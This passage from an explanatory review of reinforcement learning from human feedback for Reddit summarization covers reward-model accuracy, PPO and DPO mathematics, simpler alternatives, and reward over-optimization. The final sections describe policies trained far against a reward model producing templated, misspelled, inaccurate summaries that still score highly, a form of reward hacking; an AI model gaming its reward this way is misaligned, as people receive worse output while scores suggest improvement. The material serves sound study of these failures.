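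Huang and colleagues give an example from a 1-billion-parameter model, for a summary that begins "Been with GF for" and ends "leave me alone?" The model's values at the opening tokens lie between about −4 and −7. At the end of the summary they rise from −4.63 at "leave" to −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone" and 0.24 at the question mark. The value at the end-of-text token, 0.65, is the summary's score. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in all the outputs they examined, with nearly every value before the end negative.

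Reading the head's output one or two tokens early would therefore give a different number with no clear meaning. This mistake is easy to make in code. Programs pad short summaries so that all the texts in a batch have equal length, and the reproduction finds the score by locating the first padding token and stepping back one place. If the end-of-text token also served as padding, a common shortcut, that step would land on the last word instead of the end-of-text token. A summary without an end-of-text token has no defined score, so the reinforcement-learning stage needs a special rule for it.

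Later systems have kept the basic arrangement. Huang and colleagues cite a talk in which Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, described newer OpenAI models that use a dedicated token for the reward.

### More labels or a larger model

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

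Going from 8,000 to 64,000 labels is three doublings, which adds roughly 3 points of accuracy. Going from the smallest model to the largest is a little over six doublings, which adds roughly 11 points. At these rates, matching the gain from one doubling of model size would have taken about three times as many labels. Labeling was slow, so using a bigger model was probably the easier way to improve accuracy. The trends cannot continue forever, because labelers disagree and no model can predict the random part of their choices. The researchers reported that the 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on the full dataset, was beginning to approach the accuracy of a single person.

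Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit from size. Their reward models reached 62.8% accuracy with 1 billion parameters, 66.9% with 2.8 billion and 68.9% with 6.9 billion, an average gain of about 2.2 points per doubling. Most of the improvement came between 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

Reward models of 2025 also improve with size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the average score over seven general benchmarks rises from 70.9 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 for one with 8 billion, again about 2.2 points per doubling. But the smallest of these models beat a 2024 reward model with 20 billion parameters, which averaged 67.1. Size is therefore a good guide to performance only within a family of models that share their training data.

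### How the reward model compares with simpler measures

An accuracy near 70% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labelers' choices agreed with several automatic measures and with other labelers. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model at a temperature of 0.7, so agreement could not come from identifying which of two models was generally better.

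The measures included ROUGE, summary length, copying, and the log probability of the summary under a supervised model. Copying is the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also occur in the post in the same order. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each measure agreed with a labeler.

| Measure | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B human-feedback model |
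|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8 | 67.5 | 57.4 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| Length (longer wins) | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| Copying (more wins) | 58.0 | 56.4 | 52.7 |
| Log probability, 6.7B supervised model | 61.9 | 54.3 | 47.3 |

The larger reward model agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other. It had learned from many labelers, so some of the errors caused by individual habits and carelessness canceled out. A group of at least three labelers still did better, agreeing with another labeler 74% of the time on pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model.

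The researchers also chose between the summaries in those same pairs. The larger reward model matched their choices 78% of the time, about as often as a single labeler did, while ROUGE matched them 59% of the time. The reward model learned mainly from the labelers, so training the labelers had evidently passed the researchers' standard on to the model too.

ROUGE was no better at predicting which summary people preferred than crude measures that don't need a reference summary. On pairs from the larger supervised model, choosing the longer summary worked as well as ROUGE. On pairs from the human-feedback model, ROUGE did no better than chance, while choosing the longer summary still did slightly better.

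Log probability tends to favor shorter summaries because each additional token multiplies a summary's probability by a number below 1. The supervised models gave the shorter summary a higher probability in about 70% to 74% of pairs, whereas labelers slightly preferred longer summaries. Using a larger supervised model didn't reliably help.

Every measure agreed with the labelers less often on the human-feedback model's summaries than on those of the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, though the drop for length was only about a point. The labelers also agreed with one another less often, although the margin of error on their 60.4% is about 6 points. Reinforcement learning had presumably removed many of the obvious flaws that make summaries easy to compare. It had also removed flaws that the reward model could detect, since the policy had been trained to score well on that same model. The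 reward model's 62% on these pairs is the most relevant figure for anyone who wants to continue training, and it leaves much less room for improvement than 70% would.

The two reward models also agreed with each other on 79% of pairs from the supervised models, more often than either agreed with labelers. Random errors by labelers explain part of the difference. The rest could come from mistakes that both reward models share because they learned from the same labels. If so, checking one reward model against another would miss those mistakes.

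### Testing it with altered summaries

Agreement rates show how often the reward model was right but not which features of a text affected its scores. Stiennon and colleagues therefore built pairs in which one text was deliberately made worse in a known way. The last two columns show how often each reward model gave the better text the higher score. The figures come from the paper's appendix, where the results for two of these tests are up to 2 points higher than in the main text.

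| Better text | Worse text | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary improved by a labeler | Same summary before the edit | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Three random sentences, in order | Same sentences shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Title of the post | Title of another post in the same subreddit | 98.8% | 97.2% |
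| Title of the post | Same title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary from r/tifu | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Reference summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

For the first test, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries. Other labelers, who didn't know which version had been edited, preferred the edited one 85.6% of the time. The larger reward model preferred it almost as often, and most of the gap came from edits that shortened the summary.

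The larger reward model and the labelers matched less well on individual choices than on totals. They agreed on 76.7% of these pairs, compared with about 74% if they had rejected edits independently, and they mostly rejected different edits.

Some of the edits changed a single word. When a labeler corrected "she loved me" to "she liked me", the score rose by 0.82, which corresponds to a 69% chance that the edited summary would be preferred to the original. Another summary described a friend who smashed the poster's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula. The labeler changed the ending from "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", and the score fell by 0.64, apparently because the original ending made more sense. The researchers drew these examples at random, but only from small edits that moved the score by more than 0.5, so they exaggerate how sensitive the model usually was.

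The results for swapped roles are encouraging because measures that count matching words are so weak at catching this error. A summary that names a teacher as the gunman he tackled can contain exactly the right words. However, the test is easier than real use because the reward model compared the swapped version with the correct one, and a swapped version often describes something unlikely. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model would penalize a believable error in an otherwise attractive summary.

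Shuffling sentences also leaves single-word ROUGE unchanged, but the larger reward model scored the proper order higher about three quarters of the time. That is useful but not impressive for texts of only three sentences.

The larger reward model scored a repeated title above the single title 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model, even though the repetition adds no information. It was also worse at ranking reference summaries above three sentences copied from the post, whether these were the opening sentences or random ones. Although the larger model was more accurate overall, it more often favored certain long, uninformative texts. Labelers probably never compared a repeated title with anything, so the scores for such texts are extrapolated from ordinary summaries.

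The needless request for advice misled the smaller model instead. People posting in r/tifu don't usually ask for help, but adding "What should I do?" to summaries of their posts raised the score about two thirds of the time. This is probably because most of the training posts contain requests for advice, and the labelers' criteria included serving a post's purpose. The model had apparently learned to favor a request for advice whether or not the post contained one. The larger model largely avoided this mistake.

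Current reward models respond to stock phrases too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The team reduced the effect by finding the direction in the hidden state that tracked hedging and removing it before the reward head computed the score. The technique failed on sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, which did not correspond to any one direction.

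### Why accuracy varied so much in the reproduction

The overall accuracies that Huang and colleagues report don't show how widely accuracy varied between batches of labels. Their 1-billion-parameter model scored 77.1% on batch 13 but only 50.8% on batch 11, about the same as guessing.

Part of the explanation is that the validation comparisons differ from the training ones. The training data contains 47 pairings of summary sources, while the validation data contains 241. The additional pairings involve models never trained on TL;DRs, summaries selected for high ROUGE, titles used as summaries, and policies that had moved very far from the supervised model. One of the largest groups, with 2,669 comparisons, pairs summaries from two 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback models. The training data includes no summaries from human-feedback models of that size.

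A low score can come from unfamiliar summaries or from pairs so close that people disagree about them. No reward model can do well on such close pairs. The results for different model sizes help to separate the two causes. On batch 11, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 60.3% and then 65.3% as the models grew, so the labels must have contained a consistent preference that the smallest model missed. Batch 14 looks more like a set of hard or noisy comparisons, since the three models scored only 57.7%, 58.8% and 63.4%. On batch 13, the smallest model scored highest. Huang and colleagues point out that the 2020 team left little documentation of the batches, so nobody can say exactly which summaries were responsible.

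This kind of variation also affects how literally one can take the predicted probabilities. If the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly, the reward model would be right on 73% of the pairs whose scores differ by 1. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the score gap but did not follow the predicted curve closely. They attributed the mismatch to the diversity of the validation set. The 73% is best read as a prediction for summaries like those in the training data.

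They also tested whether a separate reward model was necessary. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, trains the summarizer on the comparisons themselves. It uses an implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

Here p is the new model's probability for summary y of post x, p₀ is the supervised model's probability and β is a constant. A summary has a high reward if training has made it more likely. Given the same comparisons in the same order, DPO's implicit rewards predicted labelers' choices less accurately than ordinary reward models at all three sizes and with all four seeds. Huang and colleagues suspect that DPO's task is harder, because changing a few weights in a reward head can move a score a long way, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens. Less accurate judgments of summaries don't by themselves show that DPO produces a worse summarizer.

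### Newer judges

*RightDiff* (2026) sorts current reward models into three families. Scalar reward models use the 2020 study's design. In "LLM-as-a-judge", researchers ask a general-purpose language model which response is better. Generative reward models are trained specifically for this task and write out a judgment before choosing. *GRAM* (2025) finds that generative models generalize better than scalar ones to data unlike their training set.

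Few scores are available for these newer systems on the 2020 comparisons, because developers now mostly use chatbot benchmarks. Random disagreement among the labelers limits the highest possible score on the comparisons. If each label has about an 83% chance of being right, as the labelers' 72% agreement rate suggests, even a perfect judge would match only about 83% of the labels.

On other data, how often newer models match people's preferences also seems to depend on how much people agree with one another. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) had three people compare answers to questions from two Reddit forums, using 60 items from each. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, agreed with them between 62% and 80% of the time. The people agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering questions and 77% on cooking questions. *DualEval*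 (2026) reports that its proprietary reward model picked the response people preferred in 74% of general conversations and 88% of mathematical ones, which more often have a right answer. A public reward model picked the preferred response in 60% and 71%, respectively.

Researchers still use the 2020 comparisons as a source of ground truth. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on preferences constructed from example summaries, without human comparisons. The model predicted the labelers' choices more accurately after each round of training, which suggests that good examples contain some of the information the labelers supplied. The study graded the resulting summarizers with a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the human comparisons.

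## Optimizing the summarizer with PPO

After training the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues initialized the policy as a copy of the supervised model. The policy generated summaries, the reward model scored them, and PPO updated the policy to increase those scores.

### The reward and the penalty

For a post x and a summary y, the policy's reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

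Here r is the reward model's score, π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model writes it. The constant β, which was 0.05 in the study's main runs, sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a summary scores 2.0, and the policy is 1.2 million times as likely to write it as the supervised model is. The logarithm of 1.2 million is about 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The penalty is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7, which leaves a reward of 1.3. The ratio is so large because it multiplies across tokens. In a 40-token summary, making each token about 40% more likely is enough to produce it.

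If the policy has become less likely than the supervised model to write a summary, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. But the logarithm's average over the policy's own summaries can't be negative. This average is the KL divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring, because putting all its probability on one summary of a post incurs a larger penalty than spreading it over several good ones. It also keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most reliable.

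The second safeguard is indirect because the penalty depends only on probabilities. An apt but unusual phrase receives the same penalty as a meaningless one if the supervised model assigns them the same probability.

### The policy that would earn the most

This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution over summaries,

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for post x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

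r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the formula for the reward cancels the supervised model's probability:

R(x, y) = β log Z(x) − β log [ π_RL(y | x) / π*(y | x) ]

The first term is the same for every summary of a post. The second, averaged over the policy's summaries, is −β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. This average is never positive and equals zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible policy is π*.

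The ideal policy starts with the supervised model's probability for each summary, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the summary's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the supervised model produces summary A 90% of the time and summary B 10% of the time. If B scores 0.1 higher and β is 0.05, B's odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the ideal policy produces it 45% of the time. If B scores 0.5 higher, the ideal policy produces it more than 99.9% of the time. A β of 0.05 therefore lets very small differences in score change the ideal policy's output substantially, even when those differences are only the reward model's mistakes.

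Adding 5 points to the score of every summary of one post changes Z(x) but not the ideal policy π*. Arbitrary differences between posts in the reward model's scores would therefore not affect π*, although they can make training noisier.

Nobody can use the formula directly, because calculating Z(x) means scoring every possible summary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^225 possible sequences of 48 tokens. Ordinary gradient training doesn't work directly either, because a summary consists of discrete tokens, so its score doesn't change smoothly with the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems by sampling some summaries and making the better ones more likely. PPO approaches the ideal policy in small steps, so the result depends on both β and the length of training.

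### One PPO update

In each round, the policy writes a summary of every post in a batch, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities so that the wording varies. The reward model then scores each finished summary once, and the policy receives that score at the end-of-text token.

The penalty applies token by token. A summary's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the tokens' log ratios. If the policy gives the next token a probability of 60% and the supervised model gives it 30%, the penalty for that token is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035.

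With a single score at the end, it is hard to tell which of some 40 tokens deserve the credit. The value network helps by estimating, at every point in the summary, how much reward is still to come. Suppose it expects 0.8 before a certain token and 1.1 after it. The token has improved the outlook by 0.3, less its penalty of 0.035, for a net gain of 0.265. In general, the gain at token t is

δ_t = (reward at t) + V_{t+1} − V_t

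where V_t is the estimate before token t. The token's advantage, the number that decides whether to make it more or less likely, adds up the gains from that point on:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so a surprise at the end of a summary counts at 95% for the token just before it and about 13% for the token 40 places before it. At λ = 1, every token would get full credit for everything that followed, which is unbiased but noisy. A lower λ relies more on the value network's estimates, which are steadier but can be wrong. They set γ, which can make later rewards count for less, to 1, so a score counts the same at the end of a long summary as at the end of a short one.

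The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. PPO limits how far it can do so. For each token, let f be its probability under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the summary. PPO maximizes

min( f · A, clip(f, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" replaces any f outside the range with the nearest limit. Huang and colleagues used ε = 0.2 in their reproduction. If a token has a positive advantage and its probability has already risen by more than 20%, a further rise brings no gain, so that token stops pushing the policy. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

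This limit matters because generating summaries takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained on each batch four times before collecting a new one. After the first pass, the policy differs slightly from the one that wrote the summaries, so the advantages become less accurate. The value network also learns to predict the rewards better during these passes.

Clipping restricts change only within one batch, and the next batch starts from the updated policy. Over thousands of batches, small changes could still add up and move the policy far from the supervised model. Only the KL penalty measures that total distance.

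### A separate value network

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a single network both to write text and to estimate rewards. Stiennon and colleagues compared this with using two separate networks, which reached clearly higher reward. The comparison measured only the reward model's scores, so it shows that the optimization worked better but not directly that people preferred the summaries.

Separate networks also let the researchers initialize the value network as a copy of the reward model. The reward model can already judge a complete summary, which is a good basis for predicting how an unfinished one will score. Its outputs partway through a summary are meaningless at first, as Huang and colleagues showed in their token-by-token example, and PPO has to train the value network to make them useful. Huang and colleagues describe the trained value network as a reward model that works on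 every token, and they cite earlier work in which this kind of initialization improved the first updates and reduced the policy's drift.

Training with PPO takes a lot of memory because it needs the policy, the value network, the reward model and the original supervised model at the same time. Stiennon and colleagues made the first three the same size, so a 6.7-billion-parameter policy involved four networks with about 27 billion parameters in total.

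### Settings and cost

| | 1.3B policy | 6.7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries written in training | 1 million | 1 million |
| Summaries per batch | 512 | 256 |
| Number of batches (calculated) | about 1,950 | about 3,900 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.000015 | 0.000007 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Final KL divergence from the supervised model | 18 nats | 14 nats |

Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or nearly 28 GPU-seconds per summary, including the time to generate the summary, run the other networks on it and train on it four times. The researchers chose the learning rates by experimenting a little and extrapolating roughly from model size, so better settings may well exist.

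At the end of training, the average penalty was about 0.9 for the smaller policy and 0.7 for the larger. The larger policy stayed closer to its starting point even though both used the same β. It started from a better supervised model, but it was also trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, so it's impossible to tell from these figures which of these factors kept it closer.

An example from the reproduction shows how such a change can affect the text. In one post, a 22-year-old who has been with his girlfriend for five years has developed feelings for a friend and wants them to go away. The 1-billion-parameter supervised model's summary included only these feelings and the difficulty of getting rid of them. After PPO, the summary included the five-year relationship, the new feelings and a question about what to do, and ended with "Completely lost". A larger reward model gave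 the first summary −3.4 and the second, which contains more of the story, 2.9.

Huang and colleagues also found that most of the tokens the fine-tuned models chose were the original pretrained model's top choice. The fine-tuned models differed mainly in how they began a summary and in ending it with an end-of-text token. Fine-tuning thus seems to have redirected an ability to summarize that mostly came from pretraining.

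### What a reproduction has to get right

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details of the procedure. Some affect the results only slightly, but a few can make training fail.

Summaries that never reach an end-of-text token have no valid score, so a special rule applies to them. Huang and colleagues noticed that the original 1.3-billion-parameter model always finished in fewer than 48 tokens, and suggested how the 2020 team had achieved this. Their explanation is partly a guess, based on the released code and the 2019 study. In their account, the policy always samples 48 tokens, even after producing an end-of-text token. The program then discards everything after the first end-of-text token and scores what remains. If there is no such token, the summary receives −1 whatever its content.

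The rule gives every summary a defined reward and teaches the policy to finish in time. However, it depends on the zero point of the reward scale, because a fixed −1 is a penalty only if complete summaries usually score higher. In the reproduction's printed examples, supervised summaries score as low as −4.0, and a policy at that level would earn a higher reward by never finishing.

Reusing the end-of-text token as padding can distort the reward model's scores, and it also harms supervised fine-tuning. The training code ignores padding, so it ignores the end-of-text token too. The supervised model therefore never learns to stop and may keep generating text until it reaches the length limit. Huang and colleagues used separate tokens for padding and end of text, and their final models always learned to end their summaries.

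Dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network, makes the same model give the same summary a different probability each time. This makes the KL penalty unreliable. It also means that f no longer equals 1 at the start of the first pass, so PPO updates the model as if it had already changed. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off in all three stages of training.

They also rescaled the advantages in each group of summaries to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This keeps the size of the updates from depending on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. They used the same learning rate, 0.000003, for every stage to avoid separate searches.

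Even with all of this, two runs of their smallest model ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model. Both earned higher rewards than the other runs, but the GPT-3.5 judge preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time.

The reproduction probably used a different set of posts from the original. Huang and colleagues made what they call an educated guess that the 2020 team had reused the 116,722 posts from supervised fine-tuning. Their policy went through those posts about 8.6 times to write a million summaries. But according to the appendix to the 2020 paper, the team used the larger set of 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning. With 5% held out, the original policy would have summarized each post three or four times.

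### Direct preference optimization

PPO needs four networks, a steady supply of new summaries and careful tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that pursues the same objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO rearranges the formula for the ideal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. Any policy π is ideal for the reward β log [ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ] + β log Z(x), whose first term is DPO's implicit reward. Z(x) is a sum over every possible summary, but both summaries in a comparison have the same post, so β log Z(x) cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The remaining terms contain only probabilities that the two models can calculate. DPO puts them into the loss normally used to train a reward model and trains the policy itself to fit the labelers'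 choices.

DPO uses each comparison to make the chosen summary more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is stronger when the policy's implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO uses only the policy and the fixed supervised model, and it generates no summaries during training.

"Direct Preference Optimization" tested DPO on the TL;DR comparisons, starting from a supervised version of GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at a temperature of 0. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of 272 responses.

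This shows that DPO can work well on the dataset, but it is weaker evidence that DPO is better than PPO. In the same study, people preferred the supervised model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, so this PPO run had improved only modestly on its starting point. On the other hand, Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned DPO's β, and DPO's performance declined much less than PPO's at higher temperatures.

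### Reinforcement learning without the value network

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) kept the reward model and the new summaries but replaced PPO. They argued that PPO's safeguards suit problems in which a policy starts nearly random and a bad update can ruin it. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are much less erratic.

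Their experiments support this. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. On the chatbot comparisons in HH-RLHF, turning clipping off made no meaningful difference to the reward. The reward rose steadily as λ increased and was highest at λ = 1, where the value network's estimates of later steps no longer bias the advantages. The 2020 study used a nearby value, 0.95.

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, is simpler than PPO. It treats the whole summary as one action and changes the summary's probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. In a variant called RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out"), the policy generates several summaries of the same post, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. If four summaries receive rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the differences from their baselines are 1.33, 0, -0.67 and -0.67, so the update makes the first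 more likely and the last two less likely. Comparing summaries of the same post also corrects for differences in average reward between posts, without a value network.

On the TL;DR dataset, RLOO with four summaries per post had a win rate 10.3 points higher than PPO's. Treating the whole summary as one action gave a win rate of 70.7%, compared with 70.4% for treating each token as a separate action. Much of PPO's complexity comes from estimating the value of unfinished summaries, which apparently brought no benefit here.

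Ahmadian and colleagues describe PPO as hard to tune without specialist knowledge. That is a good reason to use something simpler, but it also means that a better-tuned PPO might have narrowed the gap.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, notes that RLOO needs less memory than PPO and that a newer method, GRPO, has worked well for training models to reason. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) reports that a different baseline beat RLOO's on three chatbot benchmarks, although the study did not use the Reddit posts.

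### Training a small part of the model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, saves memory by leaving the original parameters fixed and training only a small set of new ones, called adapters, that it adds to some of the model's matrices. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models, training less than 0.1% of the large model's parameters.

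On the Reddit posts, a reward model with adapters reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for training every parameter, and needed half the peak memory. In reinforcement learning, adapters gave a win rate of 86.5%, compared with 87% for full training. They reduced peak memory by only a quarter at this stage and made training 1.15 times as fast.

These win rates are not comparable with those from the 2020 study. Sidahmed and colleagues compared each summary with one from an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 model, used a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge, and counted a win only if the judge preferred the summary in both orders of presentation. They also trained with a form of REINFORCE, so the experiment doesn't test adapters with PPO.

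The method did worse with the smallest model, whose reported win rate was 48.4% with full training but 31.7% with adapters. Sidahmed and colleagues say that small models with adapters fall marginally short, which understates a gap of almost 17 points on this task.

### Whether a reward model and new summaries still help

DPO, which trains the policy directly on human comparisons, raises the question of whether the 2020 procedure needed a separate reward model and PPO. The reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons, so using it to score new summaries adds no information about what people want. Training the policy directly on the comparisons ought to work just as well.

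In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that the two approaches produce the same policy if policies and reward models can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. They then tested this prediction on the TL;DR comparisons, using public Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

They trained both versions with DPO, so that only the data differed. The offline version trained on the labelers' comparisons. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on those comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because each test used 600 posts, which gives a single win rate a standard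 error of about 2 points, and the team repeated the training three times.

A round of online training with no new human labels improved even a policy already trained with offline DPO. The reward model had evidently learned something from the comparisons that the DPO policy had not. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that DPO's implicit reward predicted labelers' choices less accurately than a reward model did.

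One possible reason is that offline training cannot control which summaries the policy comes to favor. As *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out, the KL penalty in the 2020 study is an average over summaries that the current policy writes, so measuring it requires new samples. DPO trains only on a fixed set of pairs. Its loss can fall while both summaries in a pair become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. Huang and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries generally declined. The lost probability must go to other texts, which were not judged in the comparisons.

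Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap, because both of their versions used the same form of regularization. They also tested whether online training had simply benefited from more examples. Nearly tripling the number of posts hardly changed the win rate. (If PPO behaves similarly, Huang and colleagues' use of the smaller set of posts probably made little difference.)

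They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The comparisons may be enough to learn a good judge but too few to learn directly how to write. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy whose summaries the judge scores highly. If so, reinforcement learning's advantage should disappear when writing is about as easy as judging. They tested this with two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by only about one point. Online training didn't help at all when they used ROUGE to label and evaluate the summaries.

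The ROUGE result could also have occurred because the reward model was too inaccurate to help, since ROUGE depends on a reference summary that the model never sees. The two-word test is more convincing, although GPT-4o both labeled its training data and judged its results. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

For this dataset, the evidence supports the 2020 team's decision to train a reward model and use it on new summaries, but PPO itself looks replaceable. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of this approach to vanish with unlimited comparisons, since a policy could eventually learn to write directly from them. But with the roughly 93,000 comparisons available, the advantage stayed about the same whether they trained on all of them or only a small fraction.

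## How far the reward can be pushed before summaries get worse

PPO trains the summarization model to get higher scores from the reward model, which helps only as long as higher scores mean better summaries. The 2020 team expected this link to weaken at some point, because the reward model had limited capacity and had learned from fairly few comparisons between similar kinds of summaries. Researchers call it over-optimization when training keeps raising the score after people stop finding the summaries better.

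### The 2020 experiment

To find where summaries start to get worse, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different values of β, the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. All the policies were trained against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, which had been trained on about three quarters as many comparisons as the final reward model.

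The reward model's scores are log odds, so they predict how often people will prefer a policy's summaries to the reference summaries. With light optimization, labelers' actual preference for the policy's summaries rose along with the prediction. With more optimization, it fell behind the prediction and then declined while the prediction kept rising.

Modest changes in β greatly changed how far the policy ended from the supervised model. Three policies trained against this reward model with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, so halving β increased the divergence fivefold. The most extreme policy reached about 250 nats. Since a summary has at most 48 tokens, that is more than 5 nats per token, which means the policy typically made each token it wrote about 180 times as likely as the supervised model did. For the study's main 1.3-billion-parameter policy,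 which ended at 18 nats, the figure is about 1.5 times.

### What the over-optimized summaries looked like

One poster wrote in his own TL;DR that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The 250-nat policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It then described harm to his fitness and ended with a vulgar plea for help changing "this" policy.

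Stiennon and colleagues printed eight of this policy's summaries, and all follow much the same pattern. Someone stubbornly does something despite an attempted compromise, this harms the poster's life in two ways, and the poster wants it to change and begs for help. All eight contain "???", "negatively effecting", some form of the non-word "thoghtwise", "dumbass" and "pls", and six contain "stubbornly". The topics still vary with the post, from a broken fridge to a roommate's rent, and the researchers noted that the summaries conveyed the rough gist.

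The summaries repeat the same phrases because the reward model scores one summary at a time, so it can't penalize a phrase for appearing in many of them. Most of the posts describe a personal problem and ask for advice, so one template fits nearly all of them. Parts of the template also look like exaggerated versions of things labelers had reasonably preferred, such as detail about the situation and a clear request for help. The odd spellings probably survived because labelers had never been shown such text, so the reward model never learned to score it lower.

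The template also introduced errors. One poster wanted people to stop asking about old scars, but in the summary the poster wants to change "behavior of mine". Another poster's TL;DR described a girlfriend who hid her activity on social networks, but in the policy's summary she snoops through personal things.

Anyone who read these samples would have known not to release the model. A policy trained only slightly past the point where summary quality peaks is harder to spot, because its summaries may still be fluent and its reward model scores are still rising.

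### Best-of-N

Best-of-N raises the score without any training by keeping the highest-scoring of N summaries of a post. The supervised model writes the summaries at a temperature of 0.7, and the reward model scores them. A larger N means stronger optimization.

The KL divergence of this procedure has a simple formula. Rank all the summaries the model might write by their scores, and let u be the share of its output that scores below a given summary. For one random sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N samples falls below u only if all N of them do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives N·u^(N−1), which is how many times as likely best-of-N is to return a summary of that rank as the supervised model is to write it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the summaries that best-of-N returns:

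KL = log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/N for the best of N samples. The result is 1.2 nats for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512.

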